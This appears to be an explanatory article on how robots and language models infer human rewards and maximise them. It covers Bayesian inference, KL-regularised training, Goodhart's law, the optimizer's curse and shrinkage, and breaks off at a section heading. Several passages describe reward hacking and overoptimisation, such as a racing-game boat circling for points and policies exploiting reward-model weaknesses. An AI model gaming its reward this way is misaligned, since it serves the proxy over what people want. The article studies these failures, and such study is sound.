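# Choosing robot behaviour by maximising an inferred human reward, and how a learned proxy can mislead

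## What a reward function is and what the robot does not know

Reward learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine uses a person's behaviour to estimate what they want, then acts on the estimate. The evidence can be a recording of the person driving, a correction to the machine's movements, or a choice between two answers from a chatbot. The machine uses this evidence to build a reward function, a rule that gives each possible behaviour a number, with higher numbers for behaviour the person likes better. It then searches for the behaviour with the highest number. Engineers have used the method to fly model helicopters and to train language models. The difficulty is that any estimate has errors, and the search may pick a behaviour that ranks highest because of one of them.

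Much of the founding work comes from robotics, where "robot" has a wide meaning. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the word to any artificial agent, so a program that writes summaries counts as a robot. "The person" is whoever the robot acts for, which may be a user, a designer or a company.

### States, actions and policies

Researchers usually describe a robot's task as a Markov decision process, a model that divides the task into steps. At each step the world is in some state and the robot takes an action, which together with chance determines the next state. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of a car merging onto a crowded motorway. The state includes the positions and speeds of the nearby cars, and the actions include braking and accelerating. The sequence of states and actions in one complete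 merge is a trajectory. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, including states that no merge ever reaches.

The last part of the model is the reward function, which assigns a number to each combination of state and action. The numbers along a trajectory add up to its return. Later rewards often count for a little less, so a trajectory with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has a return of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Because chance plays a part, one policy can produce many trajectories, and the policy's value is their average return. An optimal policy has the highest possible value.

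In much of this work the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of behaviour such as speed or the distance to the next car. With k features,

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a),

where each φ measures one feature of taking action a in state s, and each weight w sets how much that feature counts and in which direction. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a case small enough to do in one's head. A household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 2 and 3 points. Each feature is 1 if the robot cleans that room and 0 if it does not, so cleaning the attic and the kitchen scores 1 + 3 = 4. A property that is missing from the list of features adds nothing to the score, however much the person cares about it.

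Larger reward functions often do not use a list. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies reward models that are language models with one extra numerical output. Developers train such models to predict which of two answers a person will prefer.

Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that robots are given goals because instructions are too hard to write. Nobody can write by hand a policy that reliably steers a mobile robot through a cluttered room, and the vast majority of possible programs do nothing coherent on realistic sensor input. A goal is much shorter, and a general-purpose optimiser converts it into behaviour, roughly as a compiler converts source code into machine code. This has made coherent behaviour far easier to produce, but any error in the goal carries over into the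 behaviour, and a better optimiser does not remove it.

### True, inferred and proxy rewards

The true reward scores behaviours by what the person wants. The robot never observes it, and the person could rarely write it down. The inferred reward is the robot's estimate of the true reward, learned from the person's choices, demonstrations or corrections. A proxy reward is any reward that a robot maximises in place of the true one, whether an engineer wrote it or a robot inferred it.

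A reward that an engineer writes by hand can have the same problem, as the merging car suggests. Arora and Doshi sketch a reward of +1 for an action that brings the two cars' speeds closer together near the junction, and −1 for an action that makes them differ more. This captures one part of a good merge but omits the safe gap in front and behind. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to smooth the flow among human drivers, and the true reward is low total commuting time. A designer might reasonably reward average speed instead, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes as long as people drive in their usual way.

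*Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, argues that a written reward is evidence about what its author wants, to be interpreted in light of the situations the author had in mind. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects dirt and grass, so her reward has no term for lava. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour everywhere she tested the robot, so the missing term is no evidence that she is indifferent to lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight into lava, while one that treats it as evidence has reason to be unsure about lava and much less reason to be unsure about grass.

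More experience does not by itself remove such doubts. Hadfield-Menell distinguishes facts about the physical world from facts about the goal. Given enough data, a robot can learn how the world responds to its actions, but it cannot learn a person's goal from any amount of data unless it also assumes something about how that goal shows in the person's behaviour. That assumption is the robot's human model, and every inferred reward depends on one.

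### Where the idea of inferring rewards came from

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, introduced the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that explains it. One use he had in mind was modelling humans and animals, whose rewards are hard to specify. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for the problem. They also found that even perfect behaviour is consistent with many reward functions, always including the one that gives zero to everything, because every policy is equally good under it.

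Roboticists took up the idea because good behaviour is often easier to show than to write down. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of driving, where it may be hard to state exactly how a driver trades off different goals. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the same case against tuning an agent's parameters until it behaves as desired. Helicopter flight drew the most attention among the early applications. According to Arora and Doshi, researchers recorded an expert operator and inferred the operator's preferences over 24 features, whose weights would have been very hard to set by hand well enough for aerobatics. They then used the inferred reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

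A rival approach is to copy the expert's policy instead of inferring a reward. Russell objected that rewards transfer better. A slight change in the environment, such as more noise in how the machine responds, can make a copied policy useless without changing the pilot's preferences.

Work on language models introduced evidence that is even easier for people to give. They only have to pick the better of two answers, without demonstrating anything, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Gao and colleagues note that developers have used such models for summarising and question answering, which are hard to judge automatically.

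### Measuring how well the robot has done

Comparing a robot's inferred reward with the true one, number by number, is a poor guide to how the robot will behave when it maximises the inferred reward. Arora and Doshi explain that doubling every reward and adding the same constant to each leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while two reward functions that agree nearly everywhere can lead to very different behaviour. Counting the situations in which two policies act differently is not much better, since one wrong action at a crucial moment can spoil the whole task.

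Regret avoids both problems by measuring what the person loses. It is the true reward of the best available behaviour minus the true reward of the behaviour chosen. Suppose each room the cleaning robot cleans is now worth one point to the person, and the robot can clean either the attic alone or both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic gives the first option 1 and the second 0, so the robot cleans the attic. The person gets 1 point when 2 were available, so the regret is 1. Arora and Doshi describe a similar measure, inverse learning error, which compares the value of the expert's policy with that of the learned one, using the true reward for both. Both measures require knowing the true reward, so in experiments researchers either make it up themselves or use a gold reward, a stand-in that is usually a large reward model treated as correct.

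Regret measures a robot against the best available behaviour, which is a demanding standard. A robot can have high regret and still leave the person better off than before, and for many purposes that improvement matters more. Measuring it requires a reference policy, which is a known, ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving or a language model's behaviour before anyone optimised it against a reward.

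Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true one. A standard example is a boat in a racing game that circles in place collecting points and never finishes the race. Laidlaw and colleagues count the true score as bad when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the ordinary reference policy.

A reference policy also gives a starting point from which to measure how hard a robot has optimised. The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. To calculate it, we work out how many times more likely each behaviour the new policy produces is under that policy than under the reference policy, then average the logarithms of those ratios. If the policies are identical, the KL divergence is zero.

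Suppose a language model writes ten answers to a question and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. Compared with a single answer from the same model, the selected answer is about ten times as likely to be one at the very top of the range of scores, and about a fiftieth as likely to be one in the middle. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over selected answers gives the divergence, which for the best of n answers is log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 10 that is 2.3 − 0.9, or about 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With n = 1,000 it is about 5.9 nats, so generating a hundred times as many answers raises the divergence only roughly fourfold.

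KL divergence is a convenient but crude measure. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare optimisation methods. A policy can drift far in ways that don't affect the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little to the KL divergence.

Overoptimisation is optimisation past the point at which a higher proxy reward goes with a lower true reward. The true reward may well have risen for a while before that point. Hadfield-Menell uses the word more loosely, for any case in which optimised behaviour scores well on the stated objective but produces outcomes nobody wanted. He adds that no malice is involved. The robot cannot observe the true reward, so it cannot deliberately exploit the gap between the true reward and the proxy.

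### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it this wording in 1997, rephrasing a remark about monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart made at a Sydney conference in 1975. Central banks trying to control inflation each tended to target whichever measure of the money supply had so far tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. In his own account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

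Writers on reward hacking often cite Goodhart's law. It is a reasonable warning but of little use for prediction, because it doesn't specify when a proxy will fail or how badly. Skalse and colleagues mention experiments in which Pan and co-workers built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and optimised them. Reward hacking occurred in five of the settings, and the law doesn't explain why it didn't occur in the other four.

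Goodhart's law also covers different kinds of failure. Part of Goodhart's explanation was that people change their behaviour once someone sets a target for it, but a robot that maximises a fixed function may go wrong even if nobody reacts to it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) follows Manheim and Garrabrant in listing at least four mechanisms behind the law. Choosing basketball players by height alone illustrates the mildest. Because height and skill are imperfectly correlated, the tallest candidates will tend to be slightly less skilled than their height suggests. In another, strong optimisation leads to cases outside the range where the correlation held, and the shortfall can be much larger.

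In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show mathematically that as optimisation of the proxy increases, the true reward, which measures what the person wants, may rise to its maximum, stall below it, or fall to its lowest possible value. It can reach the maximum even as the proxy loses its correlation with it. The outcome depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed and how they relate to the true reward.

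An inferred reward can be a good estimate in the sense that it is close to the true reward for nearly every behaviour the person has shown or judged. However, the robot picks the behaviour with the highest estimated reward, not a random one from that set. If the estimate is good but imperfect, is the behaviour that maximises it good?

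## How the robot infers a reward and picks the behaviour that maximises it

A robot that learns a reward from a person starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each of several candidate rewards. When the person makes a choice, the robot calculates how likely that choice would be under each candidate, then shifts probability towards the candidates that make it more likely. The updated probabilities are the posterior. The robot then searches its available behaviours for the argmax, the one with the highest inferred reward.

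*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that brings a mug of coffee down from a cabinet to a table while a person sits nearby. The person may push the arm if it tilts the mug or holds it too high. In a simpler version, three features describe each route the arm can take: its speed, its steadiness, and whether it passes over an open laptop (1 if it does, 0 if not). The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the robot is not given the weights.

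### Noisy rationality

People usually pick the option they prefer, but they sometimes slip, and they slip more often when the options are close. Noisy rationality is a human model with both properties. If r(c) is the reward of option c, the probability that the person chooses c is

P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ they could have chosen, and β measures how reliably they choose well. Suppose one of two options is better by 1 point. With β = 1, the person picks it 73% of the time. With β = 5 the figure is 99%, and with β = 0 it is 50%, because they are choosing at random.

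These probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them. Doubling every reward while halving β doesn't change them either, so the robot cannot tell from choices alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

The formula goes back to work on paired comparisons in the 1950s. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a reason for using it with robots. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the exponential one has the highest entropy, meaning it assumes the least beyond what we know. A larger average shortfall gives a smaller β. This entropy argument makes the formula a sensible default, but it is not evidence that people choose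 this way.

The value of β affects how much the robot can learn. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) varied a parameter that plays the same role in a simulated navigation task. A person demonstrated a path, and the robot acted on the reward it inferred from that path. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that assumed the person acted at random learned nothing from the path, while one that assumed the person acted perfectly could not tell apart the many rewards for which that path was best.

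Engineers often just pick a value for β, but Dragan (2019), in *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, proposes that the robot infer it along with the reward. If a person's choices look poor under every candidate reward, the robot lowers its estimate of β and draws weaker conclusions from what the person does next.

### Updating on a single choice

The cup-carrying robot considers two pairs of weights for speed and steadiness, (1, 1) and (1, 3), and three weights for passing over the laptop, −10, 0 and +10. All six combinations are equally likely at first.

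The robot offers the person two routes. Route A has features (3, 1, 0), so it is fast but a little shaky, and route B has features (1, 2, 0), so it is slower and steadier. The person picks B. If their weights were (1, 1), A would be worth 4 and B would be worth 3, and with β = 1 they would pick B 27% of the time. If their weights were (1, 3), A would be worth 6 and B would be worth 7, and they would pick B 73% of the time.

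Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with the prior:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) P(r) / Σ P(c | r′) P(r′),

where the sum runs over all the candidate rewards r′. The two pairs of weights started out equally likely, so the probability of (1, 3) becomes 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27) = 0.73.

The three laptop weights stay equally likely because neither route goes over the laptop. A thousand more comparisons between routes like A and B would settle how much the person values steadiness but leave the laptop weight just as uncertain.

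### Demonstrations, corrections and the off switch

People reveal their preferences in many ways besides choosing between two routes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan fit these into the same formula by treating each one as a choice, often an implicit one. This requires specifying what else the person could have done and which robot behaviour each option corresponds to. They call any human behaviour that can be described this way a reward-rational choice.

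| Evidence | Options open to the person | Robot behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory they could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push they could have given | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Switching off | Pressing the switch, or doing nothing | Staying put from that moment on, or finishing the planned trajectory |

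A demonstration can carry more information than a comparison because the person chooses it over many more alternatives. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that has a rug. If the person compares two paths that both reach the goal, their choice can show that they don't want the robot on the rug, but it gives no evidence about the goal. A demonstration that ends at the goal gives that evidence, because the person could have gone somewhere else. However, nobody observes the full set of alternatives, and a robot that assumes the wrong set may infer the wrong reward.

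The robot can learn a lot from one press of the off switch. Suppose that, after the person has chosen B, the arm sets off along a fast, steady route over the laptop with features (5, 2, 1). The person switches it off just before it reaches the laptop, when the features have added up to (2, 1, 0). If the weights are (1, 3, −10), finishing is worth 1 and stopping is worth 5, so the person would press the switch 98% of the time. If the weights are (1, 3, 0), finishing is worth 11, and they would press it about once in 400 times. When we repeat this calculation for all six candidates, the probability that the laptop weight is −10 rises from a third to more than 99%.

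The robot can also combine different kinds of evidence. If the choices are independent given the reward, it multiplies their likelihoods and applies Bayes' rule to the product.

In a long demonstration, the best action now may bring reward only later, so the robot can't judge an action by its immediate reward alone. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat every action in a demonstration as a separate noisy choice. They score each action by the total reward the expert would get by taking it and acting optimally from then on. This takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to solve the whole decision problem again for each candidate reward. There are also far too many candidates to list, so their algorithm samples rewards from the posterior instead of computing the posterior exactly.

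A robot arm in contact with a person has even less time. Losey and colleagues therefore keep only a single estimate of the weights, an approximation to the most probable ones. When the person pushes the arm, the robot works out the trajectory they seem to want and updates its estimate by a simple rule:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the person's trajectory − features of the robot's trajectory),

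where α sets the size of the step. If the robot was following the route (5, 2, 1) and the person pushes it sideways onto (5, 2, 0), the speed and steadiness weights stay the same and the laptop weight falls by α. The robot then plans the rest of its route with the new weights. In the first of two studies with a real seven-jointed arm, participants successfully taught the robot to do its task correctly and preferred it to one that did not learn from their pushes.

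Language-model developers use the method in the table's comparison row on a much larger scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how they fit a reward model that makes annotators' choices between answers as probable as possible under the noisy-rationality formula. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Fitting produces a single reward function, and so discards any uncertainty about the reward before anyone starts to maximise it.

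### Choosing a route

Suppose the person has chosen B over A and has not touched the off switch. The robot can now choose among three routes, C = (6, 0, 0), D = (2, 2, 0) and E = (5, 2, 1). It can score each route by its average reward over the posterior. The average speed weight is 1, the average steadiness weight is 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 3 = 2.46, and the average laptop weight is 0, since −10 and +10 cancel out.

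| Route | Speed, steadiness, laptop | Average reward | Reward if the true weights are (1, 3, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (6, 0, 0) | 6.0 | 6 |
| D | (2, 2, 0) | 6.9 | 8 |
| E | (5, 2, 1) | 9.9 | 1 |

The robot picks E. If the person hates having coffee carried over their laptop, with true weights of (1, 3, −10), E is worth 1 to them, the least of the three behaviours. D would have been worth 8, so the regret is 7.

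The robot could instead maximise the most probable reward and ignore the rest. In this example that rule gives no clear answer, because (1, 3, −10), (1, 3, 0) and (1, 3, +10) tie at 24% each. D is best under the first, and E is best under the other two.

With a different prior, the two rules choose different behaviours. Suppose the robot knows that nobody wants coffee carried over a laptop, and gives the laptop weight a 60% chance of being 0 and a 40% chance of being −10. The most probable reward is then (1, 3, 0), which makes E worth 11. A robot that uses only this reward carries the coffee over the laptop, ignoring the 40% chance that doing so causes serious harm. A robot that averages over the possible rewards uses a laptop weight of −4, which lowers E's average reward to 5.9, so it chooses D, whose average reward is 6.9.

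Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for using the most probable reward rather than the posterior average, because the average includes countless rewards that don't fit the person's behaviour. In their example, there are five states in a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero in between. One action usually moves right, and the other returns to the left end. The expert always tries to move right, and the robot has to infer the two end rewards from this. Even when the prior is centred on the true rewards, a robot that uses the posterior average chooses to stay at the left end once it is there, whereas one that uses the most probable reward copies the expert.

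That is a real failure, but it concerns one particular true reward, and the argument for averaging is about performance across all the rewards the posterior allows. Choi and Kim's experiments are a stronger challenge to averaging. They drew true rewards at random for simulated grids, gave both methods the correct prior, and found that using the most probable reward lost less value than averaging in all four settings where they ran both. This doesn't contradict the theory, which assumes an exact posterior and a correct human model. In the experiments, the likelihood allowed for mistakes the expert never made, and the averaging method could only estimate the average from samples. The results do suggest that averaging, though better in theory, can lose in practice when its assumptions are slightly off.

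### Why uncertainty drops out of the choice

A robot that averages over possible rewards, but has no chance to learn more about them, behaves exactly like a robot that is certain the average reward is the true one.

The reason is that a policy's value is linear in the reward. Take a fixed policy π and let μ(π) be the list of feature totals it produces on average, with later steps discounted. Its value under weights w is

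V(π, w) = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + … + wₖμₖ(π).

The policy determines the totals μ, and they do not depend on which weights are correct. When we average over the posterior, only the weights change, so

E[V(π, w)] = E[w₁]μ₁(π) + E[w₂]μ₂(π) + … + E[wₖ]μₖ(π) = V(π, E[w]).

The average value of any policy is therefore its value under the average weights, so the policy that is best on average is also best for the average reward.

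The same policy has the lowest expected regret, because the robot's choice doesn't change the value of the best available policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove this for any finite Markov decision process. They treat the reward in each state as a separate unknown, so they don't need a list of features. The robot can therefore solve one ordinary planning problem instead of comparing policies across thousands of possible rewards.

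Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the result to a person and a robot making office supplies. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. To the person, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the person makes one of each if θ is between a third and two thirds. When the robot sees one of each, it acts as though θ were one half and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. If θ is really 0.65, 90 paperclips would have been worth 58.5.

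The robot considers only the average reward, so the spread of the posterior doesn't affect its choice. If the laptop weights were −1,000, 0 and +1,000 instead of −10, 0 and +10, the average would still be 0 and the robot would still pick E, despite a one-in-three chance of an outcome worth about −990. It would make the same choice if it were certain that the person didn't care about the laptop. *Inverse Reward Design* points this out. Its method makes the robot uncertain about the reward, then plans for bad cases instead of maximising the average.

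This equivalence depends on the robot learning nothing more before it acts. If it can ask about the laptop first, it can take E when the answer is favourable and D when it isn't. Its behaviour then varies with the true weights, so we can no longer average the weights separately.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the equivalence to show when uncertainty about the reward is harmless. If the policy for the average reward has zero expected regret in every environment under consideration, it must be optimal in those environments for every reward with nonzero posterior probability. The robot may still be unsure what the person wants, but learning more would not change what it should do there.

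### Planning, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

The robot can score every option when there are only three routes. Real robots and language models have far too many possible behaviours to score them all, so they search in one of several ways.

In planning, the robot uses a model of how the world responds to its actions to predict the result of each course of action, and looks for the best one before it moves. Losey and colleagues do this with trajectory optimisation, which adjusts a whole path until its score stops improving. Planning can find routes that nobody has shown the robot, but the quality of the plan depends on the accuracy of the model. An optimiser that improves a path step by step may also miss a better path that is very different from the one it started with.

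Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n behaviours from the reference policy, needs no such model. It is common with language models, where generating another answer is easy. The system can only choose among the behaviours it generates, so a larger n makes the search more thorough. Suppose one in fifty of the arm's ordinary routes passes over the laptop in the way E does. The chance that at least one sample does so is 18% with 10 samples and 87% with 100. An inferred reward that seems harmless when n is small can therefore lead the arm to carry coffee over the laptop when n is larger.

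Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The system tries behaviours, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat the high-scoring ones. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used this method with a simulated off-road robot. People compared 350 pairs of short clips and gave reasons for their choices, such as a safer distance from obstacles. The researchers fitted a reward model to these judgements, froze it, and trained the robot to maximise a mixture of the learned reward and an ordinary task reward. Adding the learned reward increased the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision from 67.5% to 77.5%, a result the researchers could measure independently of that reward.

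Language-model developers usually hold the policy back as they train it. Liu and colleagues give the standard objective, which is to maximise

average reward − τ × KL divergence from the reference policy,

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model may drift a long way from its earlier behaviour and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

The exact solution to this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer y by exp(r(y)/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, rather than taking an argmax. With τ = 1, an extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. As τ approaches zero, the policy concentrates its probability on the top-scoring answer. The formula has the same form as noisy rationality, with 1/τ in place of β, except that it starts from the reference policy instead of treating all options alike.

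### The case for maximising

There is a strong argument that the robot was right to carry coffee over the laptop, even though doing so looks like an obvious mistake. Compared with D, route E gains the person 13 points if the laptop weight is +10, gains 3 if it is 0, and loses 7 if it is −10. The three weights are equally likely, so E is better by 3 points on average. A robot that avoided E would spare people with a weight of −10 that loss, but it would leave the people the posterior describes worse off on average.

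The argument works for any set of options. In a large population whose rewards follow the robot's prior and whose choices follow its human model, we can group people by the evidence they give. Within each group, the posterior describes how true rewards vary, so the behaviour with the highest average reward under the posterior also gives the group the highest average reward. Since no other rule can do better in any group, none can do better overall.

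The *AISC team report*, a study of ways to optimise less hard, explains this in terms of Goodhart's law. An agent with ideal beliefs about its goals would already have allowed for the ways a proxy might overestimate the true reward. Its choice might still turn out badly, but it could not have chosen better given what it knew. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* also defends ordinary maximisation, provided that the agent takes into account all its knowledge and uncertainty.

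That proviso requires, among other things, a prior that includes the true reward and gives every candidate the right probability. The cup-carrying robot goes over the laptop because its prior treats the person liking this and hating it as equally likely. With a more realistic 60–40 prior, it chooses D. A robot with no laptop feature would be worse off, because it would choose E at any level of confidence and no evidence could correct it. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, which also defends averaging over possible rewards, accepts that Goodhart's problem remains whenever important variables are missing.

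The prior matters most for unfamiliar behaviour. The *AISC team report* observes that the best-scoring actions tend to fall outside the cases where designers have plenty of data about the true reward. The robot learned about speed and steadiness from routes A and B, but the choice between D and E depended on a feature that neither A nor B had.

The human model must also be right, including β and the set of options the person had in mind. If this model is wrong, more evidence can make the robot more confident in the wrong reward. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may end up with a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

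The argument also depends on an exact posterior and a search that finds the true maximum, whereas working systems use samples, single estimates and partial searches. Replacing the posterior with a single estimate can hide a serious risk, as it did with the 60–40 prior, but a weak search may protect the person by failing to find the route over the laptop.

In this argument, the person's reward and the evidence about it also stay fixed while the robot acts. A robot that can influence what people want, or what they see when they judge it, can raise its score in ways the calculation leaves out. If the robot can keep learning, acting immediately on the current average may be worse than waiting or asking a question.

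Even if every premise holds, the guarantee is only about averages. It does not protect the person with the laptop in the one case in three where E is the worst route. Someone who cares more about avoiding disasters than about the average could reasonably want a more cautious rule.

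## Why the top-scoring behaviour is usually overrated

Suppose a robot arm can take three routes to the table and the person likes them all equally, so each has a true reward of 0. The robot's estimates are unbiased, meaning their errors average out to zero, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the robot picks the route with the highest estimate, it will overestimate that route's reward by 0.85 on average.

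Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They considered analysts who estimate the value of several investments and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The estimates can be right on average across all the options and still be too high, on average, for the chosen one, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen.

The overestimate grows with the number of options. If every option is truly worth 0, the top estimate averages about 2.0 with 30 options, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes ten bidders who each estimate the value of an item that is worth the same to all of them. A bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Best-of-n sampling also tends to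 overrate the answer it keeps.

Even a single option can be overrated if it has to pass a test. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers systems that modify themselves and keep a change whenever it scores better than the current version. Suppose a change makes the system worse by 1 point, and the test has normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The change passes only if the error is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about half a point.

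### Disappointment and bad choices

The robot with three equally good routes expected too much of the route it chose, but the choice was not a mistake, because no other route was better. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of what the choice will bring, and that the choice itself may be the best one available.

Errors can also make the robot pick the wrong option, and how often this happens depends on how much the options really differ. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values and a noise of 1. An error in their simulation made the disappointment look too small, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives the right figures:

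| Gap between one true value and the next | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1, less than half the correct figure. Both problems shrink as the true differences grow relative to the noise.

An overrated choice can still be a very good one. Suppose the arm has 100 routes whose true rewards vary around 0 with a variance of 1, and the estimates also have a noise variance of 1. The top estimate averages 3.55, while the true reward of that route averages 1.77. The robot overestimates its choice by a factor of two, but still does far better than if it picked a route at random, which would give 0 on average. The best of the 100 routes has a true reward of about 2.5, so the regret is about 0.7.

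### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior. If the true values and the errors are both normal, the corrected estimate is

prior mean + T / (T + N) × (estimate − prior mean),

where T is the variance of the true values and N is the variance of the noise. This is called shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate towards the prior mean. In the example with 100 routes, T and N are both 1, so the correction halves the top estimate from 3.55 to 1.77, which is what the person gets on average.

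Even an unbiased estimate needs correcting. "Unbiased" means that if we fixed a route's true reward and estimated it many times, the estimates would average out to the true reward. But the robot starts with the estimate and needs to know the average true reward of routes with estimates like this one, which is what the shrunken estimate gives. The shrunken estimate also stays correct for the winning route, because the robot chooses using only the estimates, so learning which route won adds no information. A robot that averages over an exact posterior has already made this correction, which is why the optimiser's curse doesn't defeat the case for maximising.

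If all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, shrinkage multiplies their distances from the prior mean by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. The robot still chooses the same behaviour but predicts a lower reward for it.

Unequal noise can reverse the ranking. Suppose the true values again have mean 0 and variance 1. One route's estimate is 3 with a noise variance of 1, which shrinks to 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. Another's is 4 with a noise variance of 9, which shrinks to 4 × 1/10 = 0.4. A robot that simply picks the higher original estimate takes the second route and loses 1.1 points on average.

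A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box holds 50 coins and is correctly labelled. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of these nine labels came out at 60, so anyone who chose the box with the highest label would have got 45 coins instead of 50.

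A robot that learns rewards usually has more evidence about some behaviours than others, so some of its reward estimates are noisier. If its search doesn't account for this, it will tend to favour the behaviours with the least evidence, because their estimates vary the most.

### What the correction requires

To shrink estimates properly, the robot needs to know how much the true rewards vary and how noisy each estimate is. It cannot work out both from the estimates alone. Suppose the estimates have a variance of 2. If the true rewards and the noise each have a variance of 1, a top estimate of 3.55 should shrink to 1.77. But if all the routes are equally good and the noise has a variance of 2, the same estimate should shrink to 0. The robot needs other evidence to distinguish these cases, such as repeated independent judgements of the same routes.

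One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that it isn't obvious which prior to use. One answer is to estimate the prior from all the options together, using hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as Gelman recommends. This makes the prior less arbitrary, but someone still has to supply or estimate the noise level.

Errors may also be correlated. If the cup-carrying robot has the wrong reward weight for the laptop, it will misjudge every route over the laptop in the same direction. Comparing a hundred such routes with one another would not reveal the mistake, and a correction that assumed independent errors would be wrong.

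By default, a learned reward network gives each answer a single score, with no measure of how uncertain that score is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) therefore builds a separate estimate of the model's uncertainty and subtracts it from the score. Without such an estimate, a score of 3 for a familiar kind of answer looks the same as a score of 3 for a very strange one, although the second probably needs more shrinkage.

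A network's scores would not need the correction if they were well calibrated, so that, for example, answers with a score of 3 had an average true reward of 3. But developers check calibration on ordinary answers, and very few of those score as high as the ones a thorough search finds.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where choosing the top-scoring option goes badly wrong, even though the model is accurate and calibrated, its data come from randomised treatments, and separate data are used to test it. The model fits a straight line to a relationship that isn't straight. The line keeps rising, so the model recommends the most extreme treatment, where data are sparse and the real outcome is zero. The paper shows that the overestimate can be arbitrarily large.

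### Light and heavy tails

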